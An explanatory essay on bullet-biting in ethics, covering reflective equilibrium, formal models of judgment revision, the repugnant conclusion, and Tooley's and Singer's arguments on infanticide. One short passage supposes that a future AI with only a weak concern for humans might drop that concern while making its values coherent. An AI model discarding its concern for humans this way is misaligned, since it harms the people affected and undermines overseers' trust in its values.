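# Bullet-biting in moral theory, and what it suggests about an AI's weak concern for humans

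## What it means to bite a bullet in ethics

In moral philosophy, to bite the bullet is to accept a counterintuitive implication of a theory to keep the theory. People usually do this in response to a counterexample. A critic shows that the theory implies a verdict most people reject in a particular case, and asks the theory's defender to either accept the verdict or give up the theory.

A standard example concerns a surgeon with five dying patients who need organ transplants. A healthy person comes in for a check-up and turns out to be a match for all five. The surgeon could save the five by killing this person and sharing out the organs. Most people think this would be plainly wrong, yet utilitarianism seems to imply that the surgeon should do it.

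Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the available one that produces the greatest total well-being. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick gave it its classical form in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Everyone's well-being counts equally, and promises, rights and fair shares matter only to the extent that respecting them makes lives go better. Versions differ over whether well-being is pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, or a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge. Much of the theory's appeal comes from ordinary prudence. Someone who accepts a painful treatment now for better health later seems rational, and utilitarians extend this reasoning from one life to many. The surgeon's case challenges that step because the person who bears the loss is not among those who gain.

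A utilitarian can deny that the theory has this implication. No surgeon in a real hospital could be sure that the transplants would take, that nobody would find out, or that people would not be frightened away from check-ups. A surgeon who weighs those risks will refuse to kill, and will probably do more good over a career by following a firm rule than by calculating each time. The critic can then change the case so that success and secrecy are certain, which makes this answer much less useful.

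Another reply is a debunking argument, which holds that an intuition deserves little weight because its source does not track the truth. The utilitarian might point out that the story describes one victim vividly and leaves the other five faceless. She can also argue that rival theories fare no better. An absolute ban on killing the innocent would forbid killing one person to save a million, which many people find just as hard to believe, and a ban that lifts at some number of lives needs a reason for choosing that number. If none of this is enough, she can accept that the surgeon should kill the patient in the amended case. Only acceptance is biting the bullet, though philosophers who accept such a verdict have often tried to debunk the intuition first, which makes the verdict easier to accept.

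Both parties can agree that if utilitarianism is true, the surgeon in the amended case should kill. The critic adds the premise that the surgeon should not kill and concludes that utilitarianism is false, while the utilitarian adds the premise that utilitarianism is true and concludes that the surgeon should kill. Both arguments are valid, so who is right depends on which added premise deserves more confidence, and logic does not settle that.

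An intuition is a judgment that seems right without being inferred from anything else, and it may concern a case or a principle. A case judgment is an intuition about one particular situation, such as the surgeon's. A principle is a general claim that covers many cases, and a theory is a set of principles together with any rules for ranking them when they conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* makes a similar distinction between principles, which always generalize beyond one case, and judgments, which people hold at every level of generality. A bullet-biter may therefore be relying on an intuition of her own. Many utilitarians, for example, find it obvious that everyone's well-being counts equally, and they give up a case judgment to keep that principle.

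### Reflective equilibrium

Moral philosophers mostly handle such conflicts by reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls named in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). They adjust principles and judgments to each other until they agree, and the term also refers to the resulting state of agreement. In *Reflective equilibrium*, Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) credit the underlying idea to Nelson Goodman, who proposed it in the 1950s to explain how rules of inference can be justified.

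Rawls starts from considered judgments, which a person makes when well informed, calm and without a stake in the answer. He excludes any made with hesitation. The person then looks for principles that would yield and explain those judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises one of them, checks the result against everything else she believes, and repeats the process. Rawls thought that some convictions, such as the injustice of racial discrimination, should anchor the process, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, he called even these only "provisional fixed points".

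How much a person's moral judgments can change depends on which version of the method she uses. In narrow reflective equilibrium, she looks for principles that match her initial judgments and makes only small changes to those judgments. In wide reflective equilibrium, she considers every principle she might plausibly come to accept, the philosophical arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from outside ethics, such as theories of human psychology. Rawls doubted that anyone could complete this task and thought a philosopher could at best compare the leading theories. The distinction matters a good deal for bullet-biting because in the wide version, Rawls wrote, a person's sense of justice "may or may not undergo a radical shift". Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, points out that the distinction is only implicit in *A Theory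 of Justice* and becomes explicit in Rawls's later essay *The Independence of Moral Theory*.

In reflective equilibrium, either a principle or a case judgment can give way, because both enter the process as things a person finds credible and neither has protected status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who describes a level playing field on which judgments of all levels of generality compete. A bullet-biter can therefore reject a case judgment to keep a principle, but a principle that nobody finds believable has no force, however elegant it is or however many cases it would unify.

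Philosophers who accept the method disagree about how much weight a person's initial judgments should carry. Catherine Elgin gives them a presumption in their favour, so that a person needs a reason to give one up. Michael DePaul allows for something closer to conversion, in which a person's new moral beliefs are discontinuous with the old ones. Critics who do not accept the method have complained that it is too conservative. Richard Brandt, quoted by Brun and colleagues, thought it might be no more than "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices".

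### Why a theorist might drop a judgment

A small calculation shows how a theorist could reasonably discard a judgment that she still finds plausible. Suppose she gives each of her judgments a weight, then scores a theory by adding up the weights of the judgments it fits and subtracting a penalty *p* for each of its principles. The penalty is there because a theory with many principles explains less and is easier to fit to anything.

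Now let one principle fit all her judgments except one, whose weight is *w*, and let a rival theory with four principles fit them all. If the weights of all the judgments add up to *W*, the scores are:

- one principle: *W* − *w* − *p*
- four principles: *W* − 4*p*

A theorist prefers the simple theory when *w*, the weight of the stray judgment, is less than 3*p*, where *p* reflects how strongly the theorist values simplicity. If *p* is 2, the theorist gives up a judgment of weight 5 but keeps one of weight 7, so weaker judgments are given up first. A theorist with a high *p* will bite bullets that a colleague with a lower *p* would refuse.

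The threshold is not always 3*p*. If one extra principle were enough to accommodate the stray judgment, we would keep the judgment whenever *w* was greater than *p*. Related judgments are also harder to reject than isolated ones. Suppose the three extra principles accommodate the surgeon's case and a dozen others in which killing one person would save several. The simple theory then wins only if the combined weight of all those judgments is below 3*p*. This is one reason so many philosophers decline to bite the bullet about the surgeon, since the judgments that support a prohibition on killing the innocent together far outweigh the principles it adds.

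Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, built a much fuller model and ran it on a computer. A topic, in their model, is a fixed pool of sentences with their negations, linked by valid arguments. An agent has a set of commitments (the sentences she currently accepts) and a theory, which is a consistent set of sentences from the same pool. The agent has three aims:

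- Account is the fit between theory and commitments. It falls when the theory contradicts a commitment or fails to entail one, and falls a little when the theory entails something that the agent has not accepted.
- Systematicity is high when few principles entail many sentences.
- Faithfulness is closeness to the commitments with which the agent began.

In their worked examples the overall score, which they call achievement, is

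achievement = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

Each aim's score is 1 minus the square of a fraction. For account and faithfulness, the fraction is the total penalty divided by the number of sentences at issue, counting a sentence and its negation as one. For systematicity, it is the number of principles beyond the first divided by the number of sentences the theory entails. The agent picks the theory that scores best given her commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, and repeats both steps until neither changes.

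One of their examples has seven sentences. The first, *s1*, entails *s3*, *s4*, *s5* and the negation of *s6*. The agent starts out accepting those four consequences and also *s7*, about which *s1* implies nothing either way. The best state overall has *s1* as the only principle, and *s7* is gone. Putting the alternatives through the same formula shows why:

| What the agent does with *s7* | Aim that suffers | Score |
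|---|---|---|
| Gives it up | Faithfulness | 0.998 |
| Keeps it as a commitment the theory does not explain | Account | 0.993 |
| Adds it to the theory as a second principle | Systematicity | 0.989 |

Each option loses one forty-ninth on a single aim, so the ranking depends on the aims' weights, and faithfulness has the smallest weight. If the weights for faithfulness and systematicity were swapped, adding *s7* as a second principle would be the best of the three options. Nothing in the theory conflicts with *s7*. The agent drops it because it isn't connected to the other commitments, not because the agent finds it false. Beisbart and colleagues also observe that initial commitments poorly connected to the rest typically drop out in their examples.

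In another of their examples, the agent begins with *s3*, *s4*, *s5*, *s6* and *s7*, and a possible principle, *s2*, entails the last three but outright contradicts *s4*. In the run that the paper sets out step by step, she first adopts *s2* and *s3* together as her theory and reverses her view of *s4* to match, biting a small bullet. She then drops *s3* as a principle, since the gain in systematicity outweighs the loss of fit, and finally drops it as a commitment too. The example is symmetrical and she chooses at random between equally good theories, so she could just as well have settled on *s1* and bitten a different bullet, reversing her view of *s6* and dropping *s7*.

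An agent does not always give up the case judgments. In another example, the agent starts by accepting *s2*, *s3*, *s4* and *s5*, which are inconsistent because *s2* rules out *s4*. The agent gives up *s2*, the sentence with the wide implications, because *s1* can systematize the other three.

These results depend on the weights. Beisbart and colleagues report that a wider range of weights around the ones they chose gives identical results, but they leave open whether the method itself fixes the weights or each person may set her own. In their model, whether reflective equilibrium is too conservative, as Brandt thought, depends on how much weight faithfulness gets. Brun and colleagues summarize later simulations by Andreas Freivogel, who used the same model to study where agents end up. An agent who repeats the process from the same starting point reaches the same result fairly often. Agents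 with different starting points rarely converge on one view, although their positions move closer together.

An especially important simplification here is that commitments in the computer model have no individual strengths, so a conviction the agent would stake her life on counts for as much as a passing opinion. The authors say that strengths would be easy to add. The model drops a judgment because it fits badly with the others, while the price-per-principle calculation drops one because its weight is low. Real theorists can give up a judgment for both reasons at once.

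### Two senses of "weak"

The claim that theorists give up weak judgments first is ambiguous. A judgment can be weak because a person feels it only faintly, or because a theorist gives it little weight, regardless of how strongly anyone feels it.

Rawls's rule against hesitant judgments excludes faintly felt judgments from the start. Joseph Raz objected that low confidence makes us likely to drop a judgment during reflection but doesn't justify excluding it beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the worry with a person of far-right views who also feels a slight pull towards equality and liberty. If he must discard those faint judgments at the outset, he never discovers that good principles support them, and reflection has no chance to strengthen them.

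A theorist may give low weight even to an intuition that almost everyone feels strongly. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, does this in a case where someone could save several lives by pushing a large person off a footbridge. Most people recoil at the idea. Singer explains this reaction away as an emotional response left over from evolution, and holds that it should not guide moral theory. The strength of the feeling does not raise the weight he gives it.

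In the price-per-principle model, *w* is weight in the theorist's sense. For many philosophers, the felt strength of an intuition influences this weight, but an argument can make the two differ. Many of the bullets philosophers have bitten, including the one about the surgeon, concern intuitions that most people feel strongly. Such cases are evidence that theorists will override strong feelings when they think they have good grounds, but they are much less direct evidence about what happens to a faint preference that nobody has tried to debunk.

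The question comes up for AI because a future system might mainly pursue other goals but also have a weak concern for humans, meaning a small preference that existing humans do well by their own standards. If such a system reflected on its values and tried to make them coherent, it might drop that preference, as a theorist drops a judgment that fits none of her principles, or it might find a reason to keep it.

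## Accepting the repugnant conclusion about population size

Population ethics compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Classical utilitarianism implies the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being. On this view, for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who could not accept this implication, called it the repugnant conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

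Suppose we measure lifetime welfare on a scale where 0 is a life neither good nor bad for the person living it. Ten billion people at 100 have a total welfare of 1 trillion. Ten trillion people at 0.1 have the same total, though each life contains very little good. On the total view, any larger population at 0.1 is therefore better than the ten billion at 100. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, compares the sum of happiness in such a world to the milk in a vast heap of bottles that each contain one drop. He suggested that the only good things in these lives might be muzak and potatoes.

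Giving up the total view is not an easy way to avoid the repugnant conclusion, because the mere addition argument, also from Parfit's work, reaches it without assuming that view.

### The mere addition argument

The argument starts with the same ten billion people at 100.

1. Add ten billion people at 50 and leave the first ten billion as they are. The new people have lives worth living and nobody has lost anything, so the world seems no worse.
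2. Level everyone to 80. The average was 75, so the same twenty billion people now have a greater total and share it equally. This seems better.

Twenty billion people at 80 therefore seem better than ten billion at 100. The reasoning doesn't depend on the starting numbers, so we can repeat it by adding twenty billion people at 40 and levelling all forty billion to 64. Each round doubles the population and lowers average welfare by a fifth.

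| Rounds | People | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 billion | 100 | 1 trillion |
| 1 | 20 billion | 80 | 1.6 trillion |
| 2 | 40 billion | 64 | 2.56 trillion |
| 10 | 10 trillion | 10.7 | 110 trillion |
| 31 | 21 quintillion | 0.099 | 2.1 quintillion |

If each round is an improvement, the world after thirty-one rounds is better than the one at the start. The argument needs three premises:

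- Addition: adding people with worthwhile lives, at no cost to anyone else, does not make a world worse.
- Levelling: if the same people have a greater total of welfare and share it more equally, the world is better.
- Transitivity: if one world is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.

This version has a gap, because "no worse" may not mean "at least as good". Parfit thought that two worlds could be too different to rank precisely, so that neither was worse but they weren't equally good either. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, closes the gap by also making the original people better off, which he calls benign addition. He starts with a million people at welfare 100, raises them to 101 and adds 99 million people at 1. Everyone who exists in the second world has reason to prefer it to the first. Its average is 2, so moving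 everyone to 3 raises the total and the average and removes the inequality. Huemer's version gets from 100 to 3 in a single round.

Anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion has to deny a premise. Huemer goes through the main theories that do so and gives at least one unwelcome implication of each:

| Theory | Premise it denies | Unwelcome implication |
|---|---|---|
| Average view: only average welfare matters | Addition | Adding a few miserable people can be better than adding many happy ones |
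| Critical-level view: a life improves the world only if its welfare is above some positive level | Addition | Enough mildly good lives are worse than a world full of torment |
| Diminishing-value view: each extra life adds less | Addition, in the best-known versions | The value of having a child depends on how many ancient Egyptians there were |
| Perfectionism: no gain makes up for losing the best things in life | Levelling | Mozart for a few can matter more than food and medicine for millions |
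| Person-affecting view: a world is better only if it is better for someone | Transitivity | Adding ten billion people in agony is no worse, if everyone already alive gains slightly |
| Non-transitive betterness | Transitivity | A person could pay for a series of swaps, each an improvement, and end up where she started |

The first two implications are easy to check. If ten billion people exist with welfare of 100, adding one person at −1 barely changes the average, while adding ten billion people at 1 lowers it to 50.5. On the average view, it is therefore better to add the person who suffers. On the critical-level view with a critical level of 10, each life counts as its welfare minus 10. Ten billion people in torment at −100 then count for −1.1 trillion, and 112 billion people at 0.1 come out slightly worse.

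The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several impossibility theorems that limit the hope of finding a satisfactory new theory. Each lists conditions that almost everyone would want a theory of population to meet, and shows that no theory can meet them all. Arrhenius's examples in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* (2022) include the conditions that a future is better if everyone is better off in it, and that it is better to create happy people than unhappy ones. Anyone who avoids the repugnant conclusion must therefore reject another condition or accept something worse.

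Another of his conditions, Non-Elitism, can replace the levelling premise and is harder to reject. Roughly, a slight loss to one of the best-off people is acceptable if enough of the worst-off people gain at least as much and they all end up at the same level. For example, one person might drop from 100 to 99 while a thousand people rise from 50 to 99. Repeating small trades like this turns an unequal population into an equal one.

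The theorems do not prove that the repugnant conclusion is true. A philosopher who is certain that it is false can infer that one of the conditions is false, just as the utilitarian's critic reasons backwards from the surgeon's case. Some of the conditions have serious critics. Arrhenius says that several authors have rejected the addition premise, some for good reasons, such as the inequality that adding the new people creates.

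More recent writing presents much the same choice. *More Lives Better Than Good Lives* (2026), a chapter in a collection on strange philosophical ideas, suggests that the conclusion is hard to avoid even though many people find it absurd. A 2025 blog post, *My current solution to the repugnant conclusion*, derives it from transitivity and one other principle: for any population, there is a better one with four times as many people and welfare lower by one part in a million. Lowering welfare from 100 to 0.1 this way takes about 6.9 million steps, and the final population size has more than four million digits. The post offers a choice between rejecting the principle, rejecting transitivity and accepting the conclusion, then proposes a way out.

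### The case for accepting it

A valid argument from plausible premises does not oblige anyone to accept its conclusion. We know that things move, even if we can't find the mistake in Zeno's arguments that motion is impossible. Huemer therefore asks when an intuition should give way, and lists five considerations that count against one:

- It conflicts with firm and widely shared intuitions.
- A plausible account exists of how people could have come to hold it by mistake.
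- More than one independent argument tells against it.
- Other intuitions and theories give it little support.
- The opposite view has a simple, natural explanation.

The first alone makes only a shaky case, in his view. He argues that all five apply to the intuition against the repugnant conclusion.

For the third consideration, Huemer offers three arguments besides benign addition. One is about a couple, Jon and Mary, who are considering having another child, who would have a good life but make them slightly worse off. A friend advises against it, which sounds reasonable. Twenty years later, the friend has dinner with the couple and their daughter Sally, and says it would have been better had Sally never been born. This sounds outrageous, though the friend is comparing the same two outcomes. Huemer concludes that we give too little weight to people who do not exist yet. But the second remark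 may offend because it would be cruel to Sally whether or not it was true. Sally's life is also well worth living, so the case is little evidence about lives at 0.1.

Huemer's next argument treats the number of people who enjoy a benefit as at least as important as how long the benefit lasts. Sue could enjoy two pleasant experiences in a row, each lasting five minutes. Or she could enjoy the first and cease to exist, while an exactly similar person, Mary, comes into existence and enjoys the second. Huemer thinks these worlds are equally good. Parfit disagrees about a similar case in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, published posthumously in 2017, where he holds that it is better for Tom to live to eighty than for Tom and Dick each to live to forty. Huemer reaches his verdict by adding up the value of separate stretches of time, and someone who thinks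 the shape of a whole life matters will object to that step.

The last of the three arguments is the simplest. Worthwhile lives are good, more of a good thing is better, and the value of another life does not shrink as the population grows. Extra money does less for a millionaire because it adds less to her well-being, but well-being itself has no such reason to lose value. Huemer also takes this to be the natural explanation of why the conclusion would be true. Parfit came to accept that every worthwhile life adds value and that this value does not diminish, but he still rejected the final inference that enough drab lives could outweigh a population of excellent ones.

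Huemer tries to debunk the intuition that the larger world is worse by describing several ways we could be mistaken. We may imagine living in each world and notice which one we would prefer, but that doesn't settle which world is better. We are also bad at grasping large numbers. A billion years of pleasure sounds hardly more attractive than a million, and people similarly underestimate what small quantities add up to. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times, would be about 18 million miles thick. The larger world is supposed to be better because of its enormous size, so an intuition that is barely sensitive to size is poor evidence against it.

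Parfit agreed that people make this kind of error, for example when they underestimate what natural selection can do in millions of years, but he denied that it explains the intuition. He argued that although we cannot picture a quintillion people, we understand the general claim that no number of such lives would be better, and most of us believe it. Huemer's supporters can reply that this belief may itself come from picturing large crowds badly. Still, the bias shows at most that our reaction is unreliable, which leaves open whether the larger world is better.

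Torbjörn Tännsjö, a Swedish utilitarian who defended the conclusion in 2002 with a series of steps like the ones above, concedes this limit. In *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, Tännsjö (2020) recommends "cognitive psychotherapy", which means learning as much as possible about where an intuition came from and relying on it only if it survives. He thinks the intuition against the conclusion does not survive. But he adds that nobody gains the opposite intuition this way, and that those who find the larger world better have probably derived that judgment from a theory, so it is not independent evidence for the theory.

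Huemer and Tännsjö both suspect that we misjudge lives barely worth living. Huemer observes that any realistic life mixes good and bad in ways that are hard to weigh, so our intuitions may not reliably separate slightly good lives from slightly bad ones, and we could easily mistake a life with a welfare level of −1 for one at 2. Tännsjö suggests that lives barely worth living may be much like ordinary ones, with ups and downs that leave a small positive balance, and that many ordinary lives may not be worth living at all. This makes the larger world less alarming, but only for readers who accept such a bleak view of ordinary lives. Huemer remarks that some people find the claim much more plausible than others do.

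Tännsjö also argues that we should trust the abstract intuition that the smaller world is better only if it holds however we fill in the details. The smaller world may no longer seem better if its ten billion people use up all available resources and are the last sentient beings on Earth, while the larger population lives modestly and continues for millions of years. The intuition may also weaken if the smaller world consists of ten billion blue whales, always well fed and never worried, with 1,000 units of happiness each, and the larger world consists of a vast number of people with ordinary troubles and a net one unit each.

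This requirement is demanding because the repugnant conclusion is a claim about every population of very happy beings, so a single counterexample would refute it, as Tännsjö acknowledges. Examples that we find easy to accept cannot rule out a counterexample. The whales may also change our reaction because we think human lives contain goods that whale lives lack, which is close to what Parfit believed. Tännsjö would treat that belief as a separate question about the quality of pleasures and give higher pleasures extra weight if necessary, but a large enough population could still outweigh any finite extra weight.

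People who accept the total view also face a harder case, which Arrhenius named the very repugnant conclusion. On the total view, a population of ten billion people at welfare level 100 is worse than one with ten billion people in agony at −100 and more than twenty trillion at 0.1. Tännsjö accepts this too. He finds it no more repugnant than the original conclusion if the bad lives are only slightly bad at each moment and reach a large negative sum because they last for centuries. If the suffering is intense at each moment, he says a theory could give it more weight and still keep the general form of a total view, though he isn't sure that the intuition behind this deserves respect.

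### Parfit's search for a way out

Like Huemer, and partly for the same reasons, Parfit rejected critical-level and diminishing-value views. Both also accepted that a world improves when everyone in it gains and new people with worthwhile lives join them, and that "better than" is transitive. That left Parfit only the levelling premise to reject, and his 2016 paper argues against it.

He proposes that every worthwhile life adds value, without limit, but that a large population with excellent lives is better than any number of people whose lives are, in certain ways, much less good. Philosophers call this priority lexical, because a dictionary similarly puts every word beginning with *a* before any word beginning with *b*. The standard objection is that quality varies smoothly. Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, other composers are nearly as good as Haydn, and so on down to muzak, so it is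 hard to see where a loss in quality could become too great for any number of lives to make up.

Parfit answers that very different goods are only imprecisely comparable. Being a fairly successful writer might be no worse than being a doctor, and being a doctor no worse than being a slightly more successful writer. Yet being the less successful writer is clearly worse than being the more successful one. So "no worse than" can hold at each step of a series but not between the first and last items. If neighbouring worlds in the mere addition argument are only imprecisely equal, the first can be far better than the last. Parfit adds that we should distrust arguments made of many tiny steps, since each person's contribution to overheating the atmosphere can also seem too small to matter.

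Parfit's proposal is most convincing when levelling causes a large drop for the best-off. In one example, some people have a welfare level of 200, a million times as many have a level of 1, and levelling puts everyone at 2. He says the levelled world would have no art, science or deep friendships, and that this loss could make it worse even though its total welfare is greater and more equally distributed.

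The proposal is much less convincing when the drop is small. Suppose some people are at 101, a million times as many are at 95, and levelling puts everyone at 99. For each person who loses 2 points, a million people gain 4. Parfit has to say that the levelled world is no better. He admits that this is not plausible in itself, but argues that the repugnant conclusion is harder to believe. Like Huemer and Tännsjö, he accepts an implausible implication of his view, but he gives up a principle to keep his judgment about a case, while they do the opposite.

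Arrhenius doubts that the small example contains a conflict between quality and quantity. The best things in life get slightly worse for a few people, but they may get better for a million times as many. The two worlds could even contain the same best things and differ only in how they distribute pain, in which case imprecision would not apply. He also raises a version of the larger world that Parfit set aside, in which lives contain all the best things but also enough suffering to leave them barely worth living. If that world is better than the smaller one, so is a drab world of the same size in which everyone has slightly higher welfare, and Parfit would have to rank a world of muzak and potatoes above the smaller one. Matthew Rendall argues that ranking good lives lexically above mediocre ones does not solve the mere addition paradox.

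In the 2017 paper, Parfit said he had made two mistakes when he earlier rejected the principle that an outcome is in one way better if it gives people a greater total of benefits. He had rejected it because it seemed to lead to the repugnant conclusion, but he now wrote, "We cannot justifiably reject strong arguments merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible." He also said that, instead of rejecting the principle, he should have combined it with another, on which an outcome is also in one way better if it benefits each person more.

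The combined principle let Parfit keep his verdict in at least some cases. A hundred billion people at 1 have a hundred times the total of a million people at 1,000, but each person gets only a thousandth as much. Parfit thought that the loss to each person matters more than the larger total, so the smaller population is better. He did not claim that this was enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion, since more complicated arguments might still lead to it. He had given up his old reason for resisting the conclusion, but he still resisted it because he believed that no number of people could outweigh a great loss of quality.

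### The 2021 statement

*What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) is a joint statement by twenty-nine researchers, mostly philosophers and economists, including Tännsjö. They agree that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. They also agree that the fact that the conclusion follows from many plausible principles is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that a theory's other properties matter and may be decisive.

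The statement does not endorse the conclusion, total utilitarianism or any population policy. It also leaves open whether avoiding the conclusion counts in a theory's favour. The signatories agree for different reasons, and some reject the reasons others hold. Some distrust the intuition for the reasons Huemer gives, and some read the impossibility theorems as arguments for the conclusion. Others doubt that "a life worth living" is clear enough for anyone to evaluate the conclusion.

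Another argument for accepting the repugnant conclusion is that the average view also has repugnant implications once we count people whom a choice does not affect. Suppose 100 trillion beings have already lived at welfare 0. Adding ten billion people at 100 would raise the average to about 0.01, while adding a quadrillion people at 0.1 would raise it to about 0.09. The average view therefore implies that we should add the quadrillion. If that is equally repugnant, then repugnance is a weak reason to prefer the average view to the total view.

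The statement is limited evidence of what philosophers think, because the signatories were self-selected and some had defended the conclusion for years. A year later, Arrhenius still wrote that most philosophers seem to find the conclusion unacceptable. Tännsjö doubts that most people share Parfit's intuition, but surveys and experiments would have to settle that. The statement by Zuber and colleagues does show that a sizeable group of specialists, including some who do not accept the conclusion, no longer think that implying it is enough to refute a theory.

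### What accepting it commits anyone to

Huemer stresses that the total view does not favor a future of crowding and poverty, because crowding and shortages would eventually reduce total welfare by more than the extra people added. If the Earth could support ten billion people at a welfare level of 50 or forty billion at a level of 2, total welfare would be 500 billion or 80 billion, so the smaller population would be better on the total view. Zuber and colleagues add that the enormous population in Parfit's comparison may never be possible, and that theories that differ about the comparison may have the same implications for every choice anyone actually faces. The total view could still require drastic acts in other cases, such as replacing humanity with happier beings if someone were able to do so.

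Huemer and Tännsjö gave up a judgment about which of two imaginary populations is better. Tännsjö thinks that if he could create exactly one of the two, without killing anyone or breaking a promise, he ought to create the better one. But nobody has to make that choice, so he can accept the conclusion without doing anything differently.

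## Tooley and Singer on killing newborn infants

Parents and doctors sometimes have to decide whether a newborn baby lives, but they never have to choose between Parfit's two populations. Peter Singer and the philosopher Michael Tooley have both argued that killing a newborn can be permissible, although almost everyone thinks it is terribly wrong. Tooley argued from a theory of rights and Singer mainly from utilitarianism, so they disagree about which killings are permissible.

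### Tooley's argument from the right to life

Tooley (1972), in *Abortion and Infanticide*, started with a difficulty for people who accept abortion but condemn infanticide. They need to find a morally important difference between a late fetus and a newborn, and Tooley thought that the usual candidates fail. A fetus that could learn a language in the womb would surely have a right to life before birth. Conjoined twins who can speak do not lack that right just because one of them would die if surgeons separated them. If neither birth nor the ability to survive alone gives a being a right to life, something else must. Tooley's proposal rests on the following steps:

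1. A being has a right to something only if it is capable of desiring that thing.
2. The right to life is a right to go on existing as a subject of experiences.
3. To desire something is to want a proposition to be true, and nobody can want this without the concepts that the proposition contains.
4. So a being has a right to life only if it has the concept of a self that lasts through time, and believes that it is such a self.
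5. A newborn baby has no such concept.
6. So a newborn baby has no right to life.

Tooley supports the first step by observing that I do not violate your right to something you own if I destroy it at your request. This suggests that rights protect what their holders want. To support the second, he imagines a technology that replaces all of an adult's memories, beliefs and character traits with different ones. The body would survive, but most of us would say that the procedure had destroyed a person. He thinks the fifth step is clear from everyday observation. Since psychologists had not established when the concept of a self appears, he suggests permitting infanticide for a short time after birth, such as a week, and adjusting the limit later.

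Sleeping people pose a problem for the first step, as do patients who want to die only because of a passing depression. Killing them clearly violates their right to life, even though they have no present desire to live. Tooley therefore amended his account to cover anything a person would now want if she were not unconscious, emotionally disturbed or conditioned to want the opposite. The amendment protects sleeping adults, who already have the concepts that a desire to live requires, but not newborns, who lack them.

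Tooley also argues that a baby does not have a right to life just because it will soon have those concepts. He imagines injecting a kitten with a chemical that turns it into a cat able to think and talk. He says it would not be seriously wrong to withhold the injection and kill an ordinary kitten. If someone injected a kitten by accident, it would in his view be no worse to stop the process before the new capacities appeared, even by killing the kitten. He concludes that the injected kitten's potential does not give it a right to life, and a baby has the same potential.

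This answer also depends on the principle that stopping a process is morally no different from choosing not to start it, if the motive is the same and either would take little effort. Tooley defends the principle by comparing a man who shoots his enemy with one who gladly lets a bomb kill his enemy when a warning would have saved him. The two men seem equally wicked, but one pair of cases does not show that the difference between killing and failing to save never matters. Anyone who thinks it matters can reject the kitten argument.

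Tooley's view does not permit cruelty. A kitten can want a pain to stop without any idea of a lasting self, so it can have a right not to be tortured even if it has no right to life. The same reasoning would protect a baby from torture. Tooley also worried that some adult animals might have the concept of a lasting self, in which case people who kill them are "murdering innocent persons".

### How Tooley treats the contrary intuition

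Tooley gives the common reaction to infanticide almost no weight. He calls it "primarily visceral" and compares it to reactions to incest and cannibalism, and to earlier generations' reactions to masturbation and oral sex. When philosophers dismiss infanticide without an argument, he suspects "a taboo rather than … a rational prohibition". He calls another philosopher's remark that newborn babies are indubitably persons "a wild contention".

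This is a brief debunking argument. The sexual examples show that disgust can lead whole societies into moral error, but not that it has done so about infanticide. People also react viscerally to the murder of adults, and Tooley does not count that against the belief that murder is wrong.

Tooley does rely on other case judgments. He amended his account of rights because killing a sleeping or temporarily depressed person seems plainly wrong, and his reply about potential depends on readers sharing his view of the kittens. Herok's *Biting the bullet* (2023) uses Tooley's paper as a case study of how philosophers treat intuitions. Tooley could accommodate the judgment about sleepers with a small amendment, but accepting that newborns have a right to life would have meant giving up his main principle.

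That principle also gives odd results for an injection that would make a baby deaf at the age of five. The baby cannot now want to hear at five, so on Tooley's account it has no present right against the injection. He could say that the injection wrongs the five-year-old. But a lethal injection would leave no five-year-old to wrong, so killing the baby would seem less wrong than deafening it. A defender might reply that we already think this way about conception, since it would be wrong to deafen a future child but not wrong to have no child. The baby already exists, however, and the dispute is about whether that matters.

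Persson (1986) objects that Tooley too quickly dismisses the idea that being conscious and able to feel pain is enough for a right to life. That standard would protect babies, but also a great many animals.

### Singer's argument and the haemophilia case

Singer sets out his position in *Practical Ethics*, which he published in 1979 and revised in 1993 and 2011. He uses "person" for a being that is aware of itself as existing over time, and calls a being that can feel but lacks this awareness merely conscious. He gives four reasons why killing a person is normally worse:

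- Other people who hear of the killing may fear for their own lives.
- It thwarts the victim's desire to go on living.
- It violates a right to life, if an account of rights like Tooley's is correct.
- It overrides the victim's own choice about whether to live.

He argues that none of these applies to a newborn. Anyone old enough to understand a policy that permitted infanticide is too old for it to threaten them. For this reason, Bentham wrote that infanticide need not give "the slightest inquietude to the most timid imagination".

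Pauer-Studer points out in *Peter Singer on Euthanasia* that the argument from the desire to live explains only why it is wrong to kill persons. Singer therefore needs another reason against killing babies and most animals, and finds it in the happiness that their deaths prevent. This leads to replaceability, the idea that creating another life at least as good can make up for the loss of one. In *Taking Life*, a chapter of the third edition, Singer (2011) discusses the essayist Leslie Stephen's 1896 remark that the pig has the strongest interest of anyone in the demand for bacon. If people did not eat pigs, farmers would not breed them. If each pig that a farmer kills makes room for another with an equally good life, total happiness stays the same.

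Whether replacement is acceptable depends on which version of utilitarianism is correct. The total view counts the happiness of new beings we create. What Singer calls the prior existence view counts only beings who exist or will exist whatever we choose. Both views imply that it is better to help a baby die if its life will contain more misery than happiness, unless other people have reasons to keep it alive. Singer's example is a baby with Tay-Sachs disease, which causes paralysis, blindness and seizures, and usually kills a child before the age of five.

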